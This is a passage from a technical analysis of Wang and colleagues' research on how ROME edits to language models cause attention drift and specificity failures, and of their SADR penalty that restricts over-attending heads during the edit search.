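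In contrast, copying the edited model's activations into the last few layers of the original model raised the true object's probability. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a mechanism in the final layers that normally reduces overconfidence. If so, the edited model's final layers may be lowering the probability of "New York" instead of the true answer, and copying their activations into the original model would stop its final layers from lowering the true answer's probability. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

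The architecture alone makes it almost certain that attention outputs carry the damage. The more informative finding is that they carry it in the middle and upper layers, which is also where Geva and colleagues found that heads extract attributes from the subject. Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that the attention modules mishandle the information. But heads whose attention weights had not drifted at all would still pass on altered content, and the map might look much the same.

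Later studies of edited models have the same limitation. *The Anatomy of an Edit* reports that in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, middle and late attention layers supply most of the shift toward the new object after successful edits. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) report that attention contributions rise in later layers after ROME and MEMIT edits. Both studies measured attention contributions, not attention weights, and did so on the edited fact itself, where the new object is the desired answer.

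### Correlating drift with the new object

To study the weights on their own, Wang and colleagues compared how the final token distributes its attention before and after the edit. Since a head's weights form a probability distribution, the KL divergence can measure how far the edit has moved them:

$$\text{total drift} = \sum_{l}\sum_{h} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(W_{l,h} \,\|\, W^{*}_{l,h}\right)$$

$W_{l,h}$ stands for the final token's attention weights over the prompt tokens in head $h$ of layer $l$ in the original model, and $W^{*}_{l,h}$ for the same weights after the edit. The sum covers only the layers where attention outputs had a strong effect in the first experiment.

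Wang and colleagues then tested whether prompts with more drift also had a higher probability of the new object. The Pearson correlation, $r$, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line and runs from −1 to 1. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear relationship with the other accounts for. They report $r$ for total drift and for three narrower measures, and the table adds the squares.

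| Change in attention weights | Distract Neighborhood, $r$ | $r^2$ | Relation, $r$ | $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total drift, all heads and tokens | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Subject's last token, largest change in any head | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Other tokens, largest change in any head | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Subject's last token, summed over heads | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

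All of these correlations are statistically significant (p < 0.00001) but moderate in size. Even the strongest leaves about 62% of the variation in the new object's probability unexplained, and on Distract Neighborhood prompts every measure leaves at least 70% unexplained.

The printed formulas also have a sign problem. For the subject's last token, they subtract the weight after the edit from the weight before it. If a head's weight on "Tower" rises from 0.2 to 0.4, this gives −0.2, so the largest value over all heads belongs to the head that lost the most weight on the subject. The positive correlations would then mean that the new object gains where heads attend less to the subject. To support the claim, the formulas should subtract the earlier weight from the later one. The printed order is probably a slip, since the rest of the argument concerns heads that attend to the subject too strongly.

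Assuming the intended order, Wang and colleagues draw two conclusions from the comparison. One is that drift on the subject matters more than drift on other tokens. The correlations are higher for subject drift on both tasks (0.55 against 0.49, and 0.53 against 0.42). But the two measures overlap, because a head that gives more weight to "Tower" must give less to the other tokens. Wang and colleagues report p-values for the individual correlations but not for the differences between them, so it is hard to tell how reliable the ranking is.

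The other conclusion is that a few heads with extreme drift do more harm than the sum of small changes in all heads. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, so this narrows the diagnosis substantially. On Distract Neighborhood prompts, the largest single-head change on the subject predicts the failure clearly better than the sum does, 0.55 against 0.43. On Relation prompts, where the failure is worst, the gap shrinks to 0.53 against 0.50, and total drift over all heads and tokens, which doesn't distinguish between heads, is the best predictor at 0.62.

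That isn't a refutation either, because KL divergence grows faster than the shift in attention. If a head's weight on "Tower" rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and the other tokens lose weight in proportion, the divergence is about 0.026. A rise to 0.4 doubles the shift but makes the divergence about 0.092, roughly three and a half times as large. A few extreme heads can therefore dominate total drift. Total drift may also predict well because it includes changes among the other tokens. We can't tell from these correlations which explanation is right, and the case for a few heads remains weak on Relation prompts.

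A more basic problem with any correlation between drift and leakage is that both may have a common cause. Some edits need a more extreme target vector than others. Each later head computes its key and its value for "Tower" from the same altered vector, so a more extreme vector could both draw more attention and carry a stronger signal for "New York". Across many edits, drift and the new object's probability would then rise together even if the extra attention did not contribute to the leakage.

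### Putting the original attention weights back

An intervention can rule out that kind of common cause. Wang and colleagues ran the original model on a prompt from the specificity tasks and stored its attention weights. They then ran the edited model on the same prompt, replacing its attention weights in ten consecutive layers with the stored ones. This restored only the distribution of attention. The edit stayed in place, and "Tower" still carried the content that the edit had put there.

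This reverses the direction of contaminating substitution. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Copying from the damaged model into the healthy one shows which changes can break a correct answer, but not whether undoing them would repair a wrong one.

The repair worked well in the middle and upper layers. The new object's probability fell by 54.0% on one task and 89.6% on the other, and the true object's rose by 28.6% and 739.2%. Wang and colleagues don't say which figure belongs to which task, but the first in each pair must be for Distract Neighborhood and the second for Relation. Otherwise, the 739.2% rise would bring the true object's probability on Distract Neighborhood prompts to almost 88%, more than six times its value in the unedited model.

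These percentages are relative to the edited model. Applied to the average probabilities from the main results, they give the following picture.

| | Unedited model | After ROME | Reported change | Implied result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True object, Distract Neighborhood | 13.8% | 10.5% | +28.6% | 13.4% |
| True object, Relation | 8.8% | 3.3% | +739.2% | 27.6% |
| New object, Distract Neighborhood | not reported | 24.9% | −54.0% | 11.5% |
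| New object, Relation | not reported | 48.4% | −89.6% | 5.0% |

On Distract Neighborhood prompts, patching returns the true object's probability almost to its level before the edit. The 739.2% rise reported for Relation looks wrong, or at least needs an explanation. Full recovery from 3.29% to 8.83% would be a rise of 168%, while a rise of 739.2% would make the true object about three times as probable in the patched model as in the unedited model.

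Several explanations are possible. As with the 5.26 points above, the patching experiment may have used different prompts from the main results. If the rise stopped at full recovery, the edit must have cut the true object to about 12% of its original probability on those prompts, compared with about 37% in the main results. Or Wang and colleagues may have averaged the relative changes of individual prompts, so that a few answers that started close to zero could skew the average. An answer that goes from 0.1% to 3% has risen by 2,900%. The overshoot could also be real. Heimersheim and Nanda note that some heads consistently work against the correct answer, and that an experiment that leaves them out can appear to recover more than the full performance. Under any of these explanations, the fall in the new object's probability is the safer figure to rely on.

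The repair is also large partly because the intervention covers ten layers, more than a third of GPT-J. The reported percentages appear to come from the best window, and Zhang and Nanda's warning about joint effects applies here as well.

Replacing all the attention weights in ten layers restores how the final token attends to the subject, but also how the tokens in between attend to "Tower" and to one another. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a much narrower patch. They replaced only the final token's raw score for one chosen earlier token, which is the result of comparing query and key before the head converts scores into weights. They again patched ten layers at a time, and repeated this for different tokens and layers.

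Suppose the edit has raised a head's weight on "Tower" from 0.2 to 0.4. Lowering the raw score of "Tower" by about 1 brings the weight back to 0.2 and divides the freed 0.2 among the other tokens in proportion to their current weights, without changing anything else in the head.

When the chosen token was the last token of the edited subject, this patch in the middle and upper layers changed the probabilities by nearly as much as restoring all the weights. This is the best evidence in the series that the last subject token matters. In the correlations, a gain for the subject was hard to tell apart from a loss for other tokens. The patch avoids this problem because it starts from the subject's score alone. Wang and colleagues report no patches of individual heads, so the claim about a few heads still depends on the correlations.

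In their discussion of limitations, Wang and colleagues suggest that an edit may erase or obscure other facts about the subject. The Relation result suggests that at least some of this knowledge survives, since restoring the attention weights could hardly bring back the tower's colour if the edit had erased it from the model altogether. It is hard to say how much survives, because the size of the true object's recovery is doubtful.

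The Llama models would make a good further test because ROME edits hurt them much less on Distract Neighborhood prompts, where the subject appears only in the preceding sentence, than on Relation prompts. If drift is the explanation, their attention heads should drift less on Distract Neighborhood prompts, but Wang and colleagues report no drift measurements for these models.

### What the altered values do

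Restoring the original attention weights shows that they affect the size of the failure, but not that they are its only cause, because the edit also changes the content that the heads move.

Suppose that before an edit a head gives "Tower" a weight of 0.2, and the content there doesn't affect the score of "New York". After the edit, the weight is 0.4 and the content would raise that score by 5 points at full weight, so the head adds 2 points. Restoring the old weight halves this to 1 point, so a patching experiment would correctly show that drift made the failure worse. But the remaining point comes from the altered content at the old weight. If the weight had doubled while the content stayed the same, the head would still add nothing to the score, so drift here only amplifies an error that the altered content introduces.

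An earlier study, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), offers a way to separate the two parts. It changed "she" to "he" in sentences about, for example, a nurse and a farmer, and measured how much of the effect on the model's continuation passed through the attention weights. The indirect effect is the change in the continuation when the sentence stays the same but the attention weights take the values they would have with the other pronoun. The direct effect is the change when the pronoun is switched but the weights stay fixed.

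In these terms, Wang and colleagues estimated a direct effect by keeping the edit in place and holding the attention weights at their old values in ten layers. On Relation prompts, the new object then keeps a probability of about 5%, going by the averages above. The model can't have copied the object from the prompt, so part of this probability probably comes from altered content that reaches the final token at normal attention weights, or from drift outside the ten layers. The 11.5% that remains on Distract Neighborhood prompts is harder to interpret, because even the unedited model might repeat the new object from the text. Wang and colleagues do not report the indirect effect, which would require giving the original model only the edited model's attention weights.

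*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) argues against studying attention weights alone. It proposes measuring the length of the vector that a head moves, which is the weight multiplied by the transformed content, because a large weight may add very little if the content vector is short. In edited models, this length would show whether the heads that drift most also move the most from the subject. It would not be enough on its own, because it doesn't show which answer the vector makes more likely.

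Wang and colleagues compared drift with some simple properties of the edited vector, again correlating each with the new object's probability. Other researchers had linked the size and direction of an edit to damage elsewhere in the model, so these properties were natural alternative explanations for the failure.

| | Distract Neighborhood, $r$ | Relation, $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Total attention drift | 0.49 | 0.62 |
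| Length of the vector after the edit | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Distance between the vectors before and after | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Cosine similarity of the vectors before and after | 0.02 | −0.15 |

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The small negative correlation on Relation prompts means the new object was slightly more probable when the edit turned the vector further from its old direction. Length and distance have identical correlations, perhaps because the edit's change makes up most of the new vector. On Relation prompts, each explains about 10% of the variation, compared with 38% for drift. On Distract Neighborhood prompts, none of the three explains any of the variation.

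This makes it unlikely that large edits leak simply because of their size, and it weakens the suspicion that the strength of the edit drives both drift and leakage. But the comparison favours drift in one respect. Wang and colleagues measured drift at the final token of each prompt, just before the answer, while the edited vector comes much earlier. In a Distract Neighborhood prompt, that vector depends only on the edited sentence at the start, so it is the same whether the question that follows is about the Louvre or the Champs-Élysées. Its length can't explain why the model answers one question wrongly and the other correctly, whereas drift can differ between them.

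Length, distance and angle are also crude measures of a vector's content. A vector may change a lot in directions that don't affect the later heads' output, or change slightly in a direction that their value and output matrices map directly to "New York".

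## Why does editing an MLP change where attention goes?

ROME doesn't change the matrices that turn a token's vector into queries, keys and values. But the edit changes the vector at "Tower", which those matrices take as input in later layers. The length of that vector explains little about which edits cause specificity failures, so the direction of the change, and how it lines up with the matrices of the later heads, probably matters more.

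### One change, two channels

At the edited layer, the edit adds the difference between the new and the old MLP output to the residual stream at the subject's last token:

$$\delta = v^* - Wk^*$$

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer actively removes it. A head several layers up therefore still finds $\delta$ in the vector at "Tower". Leaving aside the layers in between and the rescaling that each layer applies to its input, the head's key for "Tower" and the content it would carry from there become

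$$k_s' = x_s W_K + \delta W_K, \qquad c_s' = x_s W_V W_O + \delta W_V W_O$$

where $x_s$ is the vector at "Tower" in the unedited model. The head compares the new key with the final token's query $q$, so its raw score for "Tower" changes by

$$\Delta = \frac{q \cdot \delta W_K}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Through the key channel, the edit raises the attention weight on "Tower" when $\Delta$ is positive. Through the value channel, the term $\delta W_V W_O$ changes what the head carries from "Tower" at any given weight.

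The query can change too. After the edited layer, successive attention heads move information from "Tower" to the final token, so traces of $\delta$ reach the vector from which later heads compute their queries. Elhage and colleagues studied how one attention head's output feeds another's queries, keys or values in small transformers without MLPs. An MLP writes into the same residual stream as the heads, so editing it can also change the queries, keys and values of later heads.

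A head reads only a small part of the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, each head projects the stream's 1,600 dimensions down to 64, using separate matrices for keys and values. A given $\delta$ may therefore have a large component that changes the head's keys through $W_K$ but not its values through $W_V$, or the reverse. The same edit can increase one head's attention to the subject, change the content that a second head carries, and do both to a third.

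Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, describe an edit that acted through the value channel. They used ROME to make GPT-2 answer "Intel" to a prompt about a controller. Before the edit, one head in layer 15 attended to the token "controller" and its output favoured that word. After the edit, its output favoured "Intel". They don't report how the head's attention weight changed, so the key channel may have contributed as well.

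### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Take a head at the final token that can attend to four tokens, one of them "Tower", and gives all four the same raw score. Each then has a weight of 0.25. If the edit raises the score of "Tower" by 2, its weight becomes

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + 3} \approx 0.71$$

and each of the other tokens drops to about 0.10. Even if the value vector at "Tower" is exactly what it was, it now counts about 2.8 times as much.

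Now let the value change as well. Suppose that at full weight the content at "Tower" would add 1 point to the score of "New York" before the edit and 6 points after it. The head's attention contribution to "New York" is then:

| | Old key (weight 0.25) | New key (weight 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| Old value (1 point) | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| New value (6 points) | 1.50 | 4.27 |

The whole edit raises the contribution by about 4 points. The new key alone would have raised it by 0.46 and the new value alone by 1.25, so more than half of the increase appears only when both change. Because the channels multiply, no fixed share of the damage belongs to the attention weights.

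The same $\Delta$ can also shift attention a lot in some heads and hardly at all in others, depending on how much weight each head gave the subject before the edit. Adding $\Delta$ to the score multiplies the odds of attending to the subject, $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$, by $e^{\Delta}$. An increase of 2 therefore raises a weight of 0.01 to only 0.07, but a weight of 0.5 to 0.88.

Competition from other tokens matters for the same reason. Suppose the prompt goes on to ask about the Louvre, and the head gives "Louvre" a score of 3 and the remaining tokens 0. "Tower" then starts with an attention weight of 0.04, and the same score increase of 2 raises it to 0.25, while "Louvre" still gets 0.68. This might partly explain why ROME edits hurt the Llama models less on Distract Neighborhood prompts than on Relation prompts, which have no second subject to compete for attention. It can't be the full explanation,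 since GPT-NeoX fails badly on both.

Extra attention to "Tower" also affects the two tasks differently. For "The color of Eiffel Tower is", the model has to get the colour from the vector at "Tower" too, if recall follows its usual route. A head that attends more to "Tower" will carry over more of the information there, which may include the colour. On Relation prompts, then, extra attention does harm only to the extent that this information favours "New York" over the true answer, and that effect comes through the value channel. On Distract Neighborhood prompts, extra attention to "Tower" can do harm even without new content, because it takes weight away from the subject of the question.

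### The subject comes before the question

In an unedited model, the relation determines which heads draw information from the subject. It does this through the query at the final token, which can depend on the whole question. The key at "Tower" can't depend on later words, so $\delta$ is present whatever the rest of the prompt is.

An edit could still be specific in principle, but $\delta W_K$ would have to match the queries from questions about location and not those from questions about colour or height. Nothing in ROME's objective steers gradient descent towards such a $\delta$ during the search for the target vector, because none of the objective's prompts are about colour or height.

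In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion by locating where the model processes the relation. They repeated the noise-and-restore test that Meng and colleagues used to choose ROME's layer, but added the noise to the words that express the relation. In GPT-2 XL, restoring outputs at the last token of the relation, which is also the last token of the prompt, recovered 2.23 percentage points of the right answer's probability on average across layers. No other position recovered more than 0.06, and the subject's last token recovered 0.04. The model builds up its representation of the relation at the end of the prompt, over many layers, and an edit at the subject has no access to it. They conclude that such edits tend to take effect whichever relation the prompt asks about. In their example, an edit that makes the footballer Marco Reus a British citizen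 also makes the model give British answers to questions about his wife.

This argument does not fully hold when part of the question comes before the subject. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025), which deals with conflicts between several edits to one subject, notes that the MLP key depends on both the subject and the text before it. In "The color of Eiffel Tower is", the word "color" comes first, so the vector at "Tower" can reflect it. In a Distract Neighborhood prompt, the question always follows the edited sentence, so the argument holds strictly.

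The qualification probably offers little protection in practice. ROME averages its key over random preceding texts so that the edit will take effect in any context, including contexts that already contain half of a different question. For example, after an edit changed the designer Thierry Mugler's home country from France to China, Yao, Zhang and colleagues asked for the official currency of his home country, with the words about currency placed before his name. The edited model answered "China", and the head that had extracted the currency before the edit now extracted the country.

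### Why an edit would recruit attention

The algebra so far shows that an edit can shift attention, but not why the shift would tend to be towards the subject. A $\delta$ in a random direction would lower the score of "Tower" about as often as it raised it. The tendency must come from how ROME finds the target vector.

Consider one head again, and let $u_s$ be the number of points that the content at "Tower" would add to "New York" at full weight. Let $u_o$ be the corresponding average for the other tokens, and $\alpha$ the weight on "Tower". The head contributes

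$$c = \alpha u_s + (1-\alpha)\,u_o$$

and gradient descent can increase $c$ by changing either the content or the raw score $z_s$ of "Tower":

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial u_s} = \alpha, \qquad \frac{\partial c}{\partial z_s} = \alpha(1-\alpha)(u_s - u_o)$$

When the search begins, the content at "Tower" favours "New York" no more than the content at other tokens does, so $u_s - u_o$ is close to zero and extra attention to "Tower" has almost no effect. Once that content starts to favour "New York", a higher attention score increases its contribution, and the increase is larger when the content is stronger. With $\alpha = 0.25$ and $u_o = 0$, the contribution rises by about 0.19 per point of raw score when $u_s = 1$ and by about 1.1 when $u_s = 6$. Changes made through the value channel therefore make changes through the key channel more effective.

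Gradient descent also can't keep strengthening the content sent through the value channel just by making the target vector longer, because a transformer rescales each vector to a standard size before it enters an attention layer. If a head gives "Tower" a weight of 0.05, it passes on only a twentieth of that content, and raising the weight may be the only way to pass on much more.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports the same difficulty with edits made directly to attention heads. Changing only a head's values worked poorly because the signal was averaged over all the positions the head attended to, which left it about a third as strong as the signal from an MLP unit. Changing the queries and keys as well succeeded because it made the head attend to the positions with the relevant content. Those edits were deliberate, whereas ROME's effect on attention is a by-product, but in both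 cases the content has to pass through the same weighted average.

Wang and colleagues propose that drift arises because ROME's objective rewards a high probability for the new object without specifying how the model should arrive at it. One way to satisfy the objective is to shape the subject's vector so that later attention heads prioritize it. Wang and colleagues call this a shortcut, which hard-codes the answer into the model's computation "rather than truly integrating it into the model". It isn't clear what true integration would be, since any edit of this kind ends up as a changed vector at one token. The narrower, testable part of their hypothesis is that gradient descent makes the subject attract attention because that is an effective way to raise the new object's probability.

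The group behind *Relation Also Knows* has a related idea, which leaves open the means by which the subject takes over. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Path Alignment*, define a "subject-dominant shortcut" as an edit after which the new object $o^*$ hardly depends on the relation any more:

$$P(o^* \mid s, r) \approx P(o^* \mid s)$$

They made 100 edits in GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5 7B and used causal tracing to compare how much the answer depended on MLP outputs at different tokens before and after each edit. Dependence on the subject's last token grew far more than dependence on the relation's last token. But ROME-like methods store the new answer in the MLP output at the subject's last token, so a large increase there is almost guaranteed. The comparison also can't separate the key channel from the value channel.

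Taken literally, the definition overstates the problem. After a ROME edit to GPT-J, Wang and colleagues measured an average probability of 99.4% for the new object on the edited prompt and 48.4% on Relation prompts. The relation still roughly halves the probability, but it should reduce it much more.

### Blocking the gradient through the attention weights

If gradient descent uses attention as a shortcut, blocking gradients through the attention weights should make edits more specific and some facts harder to edit. Wang and colleagues tested this with 100 ROME edits in GPT-2 XL. While searching for the target vector, they treated the attention weights as constants when computing gradients, so each step optimized only the content that the heads carry. In the single-head formula above, this keeps the derivative with respect to $u_s$ and removes the one with respect to $z_s$. They call the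 variant ROME-AWD, for "attention weight optimization disabled".

Under ordinary ROME, the new object had an average probability above 95%. With the block, its probability was either very high or very low, depending on the fact. Wang and colleagues classed the facts that still exceeded 95%, about half of them, as easy to edit and the rest as hard to edit. They then compared both methods on both groups, measuring specificity with the Distract Neighborhood task.

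| | Edit success | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy facts, no edit | 18.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |
| Easy facts, ROME | 100.0 | 100.0 | 16.0 |
| Easy facts, ROME-AWD | 100.0 | 91.0 | 40.3 |
| Hard facts, no edit | 14.3 | 13.6 | 54.5 |
| Hard facts, ROME | 98.4 | 90.9 | 9.0 |
| Hard facts, ROME-AWD | 71.4 | 77.2 | 37.7 |

The easy facts provide the better evidence. Ordinary ROME lowered their specificity by 40 points, and the block restored 24 of those. Their perfect edit success under ROME-AWD means little, because Wang and colleagues sorted the facts by how well ROME-AWD had worked on them. But the sorting ensures that the new object has a probability above 0.95 on every edited prompt in this group, so the gain in specificity doesn't come from failed edits. The gain suggests that ordinary ROME uses shifts in attention even for facts it could have changed without them, as one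 would expect from an objective that doesn't penalize such shifts.

The gain came with a drop in generalisation on the easy facts, from 100 to 91, so the edits had become somewhat narrower. Some of the extra attention may help the model recognise a reworded question, or the blocked edits may just be weaker everywhere except on the exact prompt used for the edit.

For the hard facts, specificity rose by 29 points, but edit success fell by 27 and generalisation by 14. Part of the specificity gain comes from failed edits, which can't leak into other prompts. The lower success rate still fits the idea that these facts depend on the key channel, as does a correlation reported by Wang and colleagues. They defined a fact's difficulty as one minus the probability of the new object under ROME-AWD, and found that it correlated at 0.748 with the amount of attention drift under ordinary ROME. Facts that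 were harder to change through content alone tended to be the ones for which ordinary ROME moved attention more.

That is a closer relationship than any between drift and leakage in GPT-J. However, the probabilities under ROME-AWD cluster at the two extremes, so the correlation largely reflects a difference between two groups rather than a smooth trend. Hard facts may also need a larger overall change to the subject's vector, which could move attention more even if attention is not why the edit works. Holmov and colleagues have since made the stronger claim that over-attention is how edits succeed, based on attention contributions, which combine both channels.

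The hard facts may also have failed because the search used only part of the gradient. Blocking the rest changes the directions in which the search moves but leaves the objective the same. The attention weights still change with every new trial vector, but the gradient no longer includes the effect of that change. A step that improves the content may also lower the weight on "Tower", and gradient descent would have no signal to correct it. So a low probability under ROME-AWD may mean that no suitable vector exists without a shift in attention, or only that the search didn't find one.

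For the same reason, the block does not guarantee that attention stays where it was. The target vector it produces still changes the key at "Tower", and the edited model computes its attention weights from that key as usual. The block removes only the pressure to move the weights in a useful direction. Wang and colleagues report no attention weights for the ROME-AWD edits, so the claim that these edits cause less drift remains an assumption. The 16 or 17 points of specificity that both groups still lose could come from altered content, unrewarded drift, or both.

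The experiment is also small, covering 100 edits in one model of 1.5 billion parameters. With roughly 50 facts in each group, a single fact shifts edit success by about two points. The 24-point gain on the easy facts is too large to come from one or two facts, but small differences between the groups, such as 40.3 against 37.7, are not meaningful. There are no results for the Relation task, where the failure is worst.

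A cleaner test would use a technique from Elhage and colleagues to freeze the attention weights at their original values throughout the search for the target vector. The gradients would then be exact, and the result would show which facts the value channel can carry alone. Unfreezing the weights afterwards would show how far attention drifts when the search has not rewarded drift.

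## How can attention be restricted while an edit is made?

When Wang and colleagues blocked gradients through the attention weights, ROME's edits became more specific, but for about half of the facts the new object no longer reached a probability of 95%. Their milder remedy, Selective Attention Drift Restriction (SADR), still lets gradient descent use attention to raise the new object's probability, but adds a penalty when a head attends too strongly to the edited subject.

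### The algorithm

For the Eiffel Tower edit, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the original model on the edit prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is located in", once with each of ROME's random prefixes. Store the attention weights that each head at the final token gives to all the tokens.
2. In each layer, find the largest weight that any head gives to "Tower". This is the layer's threshold.
3. Begin ROME's search for the target vector. At every step, put the trial vector in place, recompute the attention weights, and select the heads whose weight on "Tower" now exceeds the threshold of their layer.
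4. For each selected head, compute the KL divergence between the stored weights and the current ones. Add these up, multiply the sum by a constant $\gamma$, and add the result to ROME's objective.
5. When the search ends, write the resulting vector $v^*$ into the MLP as usual.

In symbols, the penalty for a trial vector $z$ is an average over the prefixed prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SADR}}(z) = \frac{R_1(z) + \dots + R_N(z)}{N}, \qquad R_j(z) = \sum_{l,\; h \in H_l(S_j)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(W_{l,h}(S_j)\,\|\,W^{z}_{l,h}(S_j)\right)$$

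Here $S_j$ is the edit prompt with the $j$-th of $N$ prefixes in front, and $R_j(z)$ is the penalty on that prompt. $W_{l,h}(S_j)$ is the list of attention weights that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives from the final token to every token of $S_j$ in the original model, and $W^{z}_{l,h}(S_j)$ is the same list with $z$ in place. Writing $[s]$ for the entry that belongs to the subject's last token, the threshold $M_l$ and the set of selected heads $H_l$ are

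$$M_l(S_j) = \max_h W_{l,h}(S_j)[s], \qquad H_l(S_j) = \{h : W^{z}_{l,h}(S_j)[s] > M_l(S_j)\}$$

With $\mathcal{L}(z)$ for ROME's own objective, the target vector becomes

$$v^* = \arg\min_z \left(\mathcal{L}(z) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SADR}}(z)\right)$$

The penalty applies only during the search for the target vector. The edit still changes only MLP weights, and the edited model runs without any extra component. MEMIT and PMET also search for a target vector before they change any weights, so the same penalty can be added to their objectives.

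Wang and colleagues reselect heads at each step instead of fixing a list in advance, because different heads extract different kinds of facts. The heads that over-attend after an edit to a location may differ from those that over-attend after an edit to someone's mother tongue.

### One layer by hand

Suppose a layer has four heads and a trial vector changes their weights on "Tower" as shown below. The threshold is the largest original weight, 0.40. For simplicity, the example treats all other tokens as one.

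| Head | Original weight | Weight with trial vector | Selected? | KL divergence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.35 | no | 0.17 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.70 | yes | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.45 | yes | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.06 | no | 0.001 | 0 |

For the second head, the calculation is

$$0.25 \ln\frac{0.25}{0.70} + 0.75 \ln\frac{0.75}{0.30} \approx 0.43$$

The first head's attention to "Tower" more than triples, but the head is not penalised because 0.35 is still below the threshold. The third head's attention is above the threshold but has barely changed, so its penalty is close to zero. Although Wang and colleagues describe the selected heads as those with severe drift, the rule selects heads by their level of attention after the edit, not by how much it has changed.

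SADR therefore acts more like a ceiling than a way of restoring the original weights. The first head can rise from 0.10 to 0.40 without penalty. At 0.41 the penalty jumps from zero to about 0.24, because the divergence is measured from the head's own starting point. The penalty then pushes the weight down, but only until the head is under the threshold again. A head that started low may well end up just below the ceiling, with several times its original attention on the subject.

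The order of the two distributions in the divergence also matters. With the original weights first, the penalty grows without limit as a head's attention to a token it used to attend to falls toward zero. If the second head moved all its attention to "Tower" and ignored the rest of the prompt, its penalty would be infinite, compared with only 1.39 if the order were reversed.

### From the edit prompt to other prompts

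SADR measures attention only on the edit prompt, where a strong focus on "Tower" does no harm. The damage occurs on other prompts, such as "The color of Eiffel Tower is", which the penalty does not cover. SADR can help on those prompts only if a target vector that draws less attention on the edit prompt also draws less attention on them. The random prefixes change the text before the subject but not the question after it.

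Some transfer from the location question to the colour question is plausible, because the change in a head's raw score for "Tower" depends on how well $\delta$, the edit's change to the vector there, matches the query at the final token. If a head's queries for location and colour are similar, a $\delta$ that raises the score less for one question will tend to raise it less for the other. But the search could also lower the penalty by changing only the part of $\delta W_K$ that matches location queries, which would not help with the colour question.

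A head can also stay under the threshold on the edit prompt but over-attend on a prompt where it is important. In the example, the first head's weight on "Tower" rises from 0.10 to 0.35 without a penalty, an increase of about 1.6 in its raw score. Suppose the same head is important for questions about colour and, on such a prompt, gives "Tower" a weight of 0.40 before the edit. The same increase in raw score would raise that weight to 0.76.

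Wang and colleagues select heads dynamically on the grounds that different heads serve different relations. If so, the heads most active on a location prompt are not necessarily the ones that need to be restrained on a colour prompt, and the restraint may not transfer fully. Distract Neighborhood prompts should be an easier case because they end with the same relation as the edit prompt, so the queries at the final token are probably more alike. That fits the results on GPT-J with ROME, where SADR recovers a larger share of the lost score on Distract Neighborhood than on Relation.

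One could also compute the penalty on prompts about other attributes of the subject. This would not be a radical change, since ROME already includes one extra prompt, "Eiffel Tower is a", to control essence drift. Someone would have to choose the extra prompts, though, and Wang and colleagues report no such variant.

### Restricting some heads or all of them

Wang and colleagues compared restricting only selected heads with a simpler penalty on every head, using ROME on GPT-J with several values of $\gamma$. They measured edit success as the average of the Efficacy and Paraphrase Scores, and specificity as the average of the Neighbourhood, Relation and Distract Neighborhood Scores. Restricting only the selected heads gave better results on both measures across the values they tried. They conclude that the harm comes from attention beyond what the original model would give, not from attention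 drift in itself.

For the same $\gamma$, a penalty on all heads is larger because it adds up more terms. In the worked example it would be about 0.60 instead of 0.43. The choice of heads also seems to matter, since a larger penalty alone should lower edit success but improve specificity, and the all-heads penalty did worse on both. One likely reason is that it also penalizes changes unrelated to over-attention, such as a head attending less to the subject or shifting its attention among the other tokens. The new fact has to reach the final token, and restricting every head leaves fewer ways for it to do so.

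This adds some support to the claim that a limited number of heads cause most of the specificity failures. The correlations were weak evidence for that claim, particularly on Relation prompts. Because the comparison averages three specificity scores, it can't show whether selecting heads helps on Relation prompts in particular. It also doesn't test the choice of threshold. A rule that selected the heads with the largest increase, which would include the first head in the example, might do better or worse.

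### Strength, steps and running time

The results depend little on $\gamma$, at least for ROME on GPT-J. Wang and colleagues raised $\gamma$ from 0.005 to 0.04 on a random sample of 500 facts. The Relation Score rose from 33.83 to 34.13 and the Distract Neighborhood Score from 49.08 to 50.66, while the Efficacy Score stayed at 99.80 and the Paraphrase Score at 95.60. Raising $\gamma$ further made almost no difference. Without the penalty, the Relation Score on the same sample was 13.17, so a $\gamma$ of 0.005 was enough to produce nearly all of the gain.

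Wang and colleagues attribute this to SADR restraining only heads that over-attend compared with the original model. The ceiling makes that explanation plausible, because once $\gamma$ is large enough to keep most heads under their thresholds, a larger value has few heads left to restrain. The choice of facts seems to matter more than $\gamma$, since the Relation Score with SADR was only 27.75 on all 1,683 facts.

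For the main experiments, they tuned $\gamma$ and the number of optimisation steps on validation data, separately for each model and method.

| $\gamma$ / steps | ROME | MEMIT | PMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.08 / 80 | 0.08 / 80 | 0.08 / 40 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.01 / 80 | 0.005 / 20 | 0.08 / 40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.04 / 80 | 0.01 / 80 | 0.01 / 80 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.01 / 80 | 0.04 / 80 | 0.005 / 20 |
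| GPT-NeoX 20B | 0.01 / 80 | 0.005 / 80 | 0.002 / 20 |

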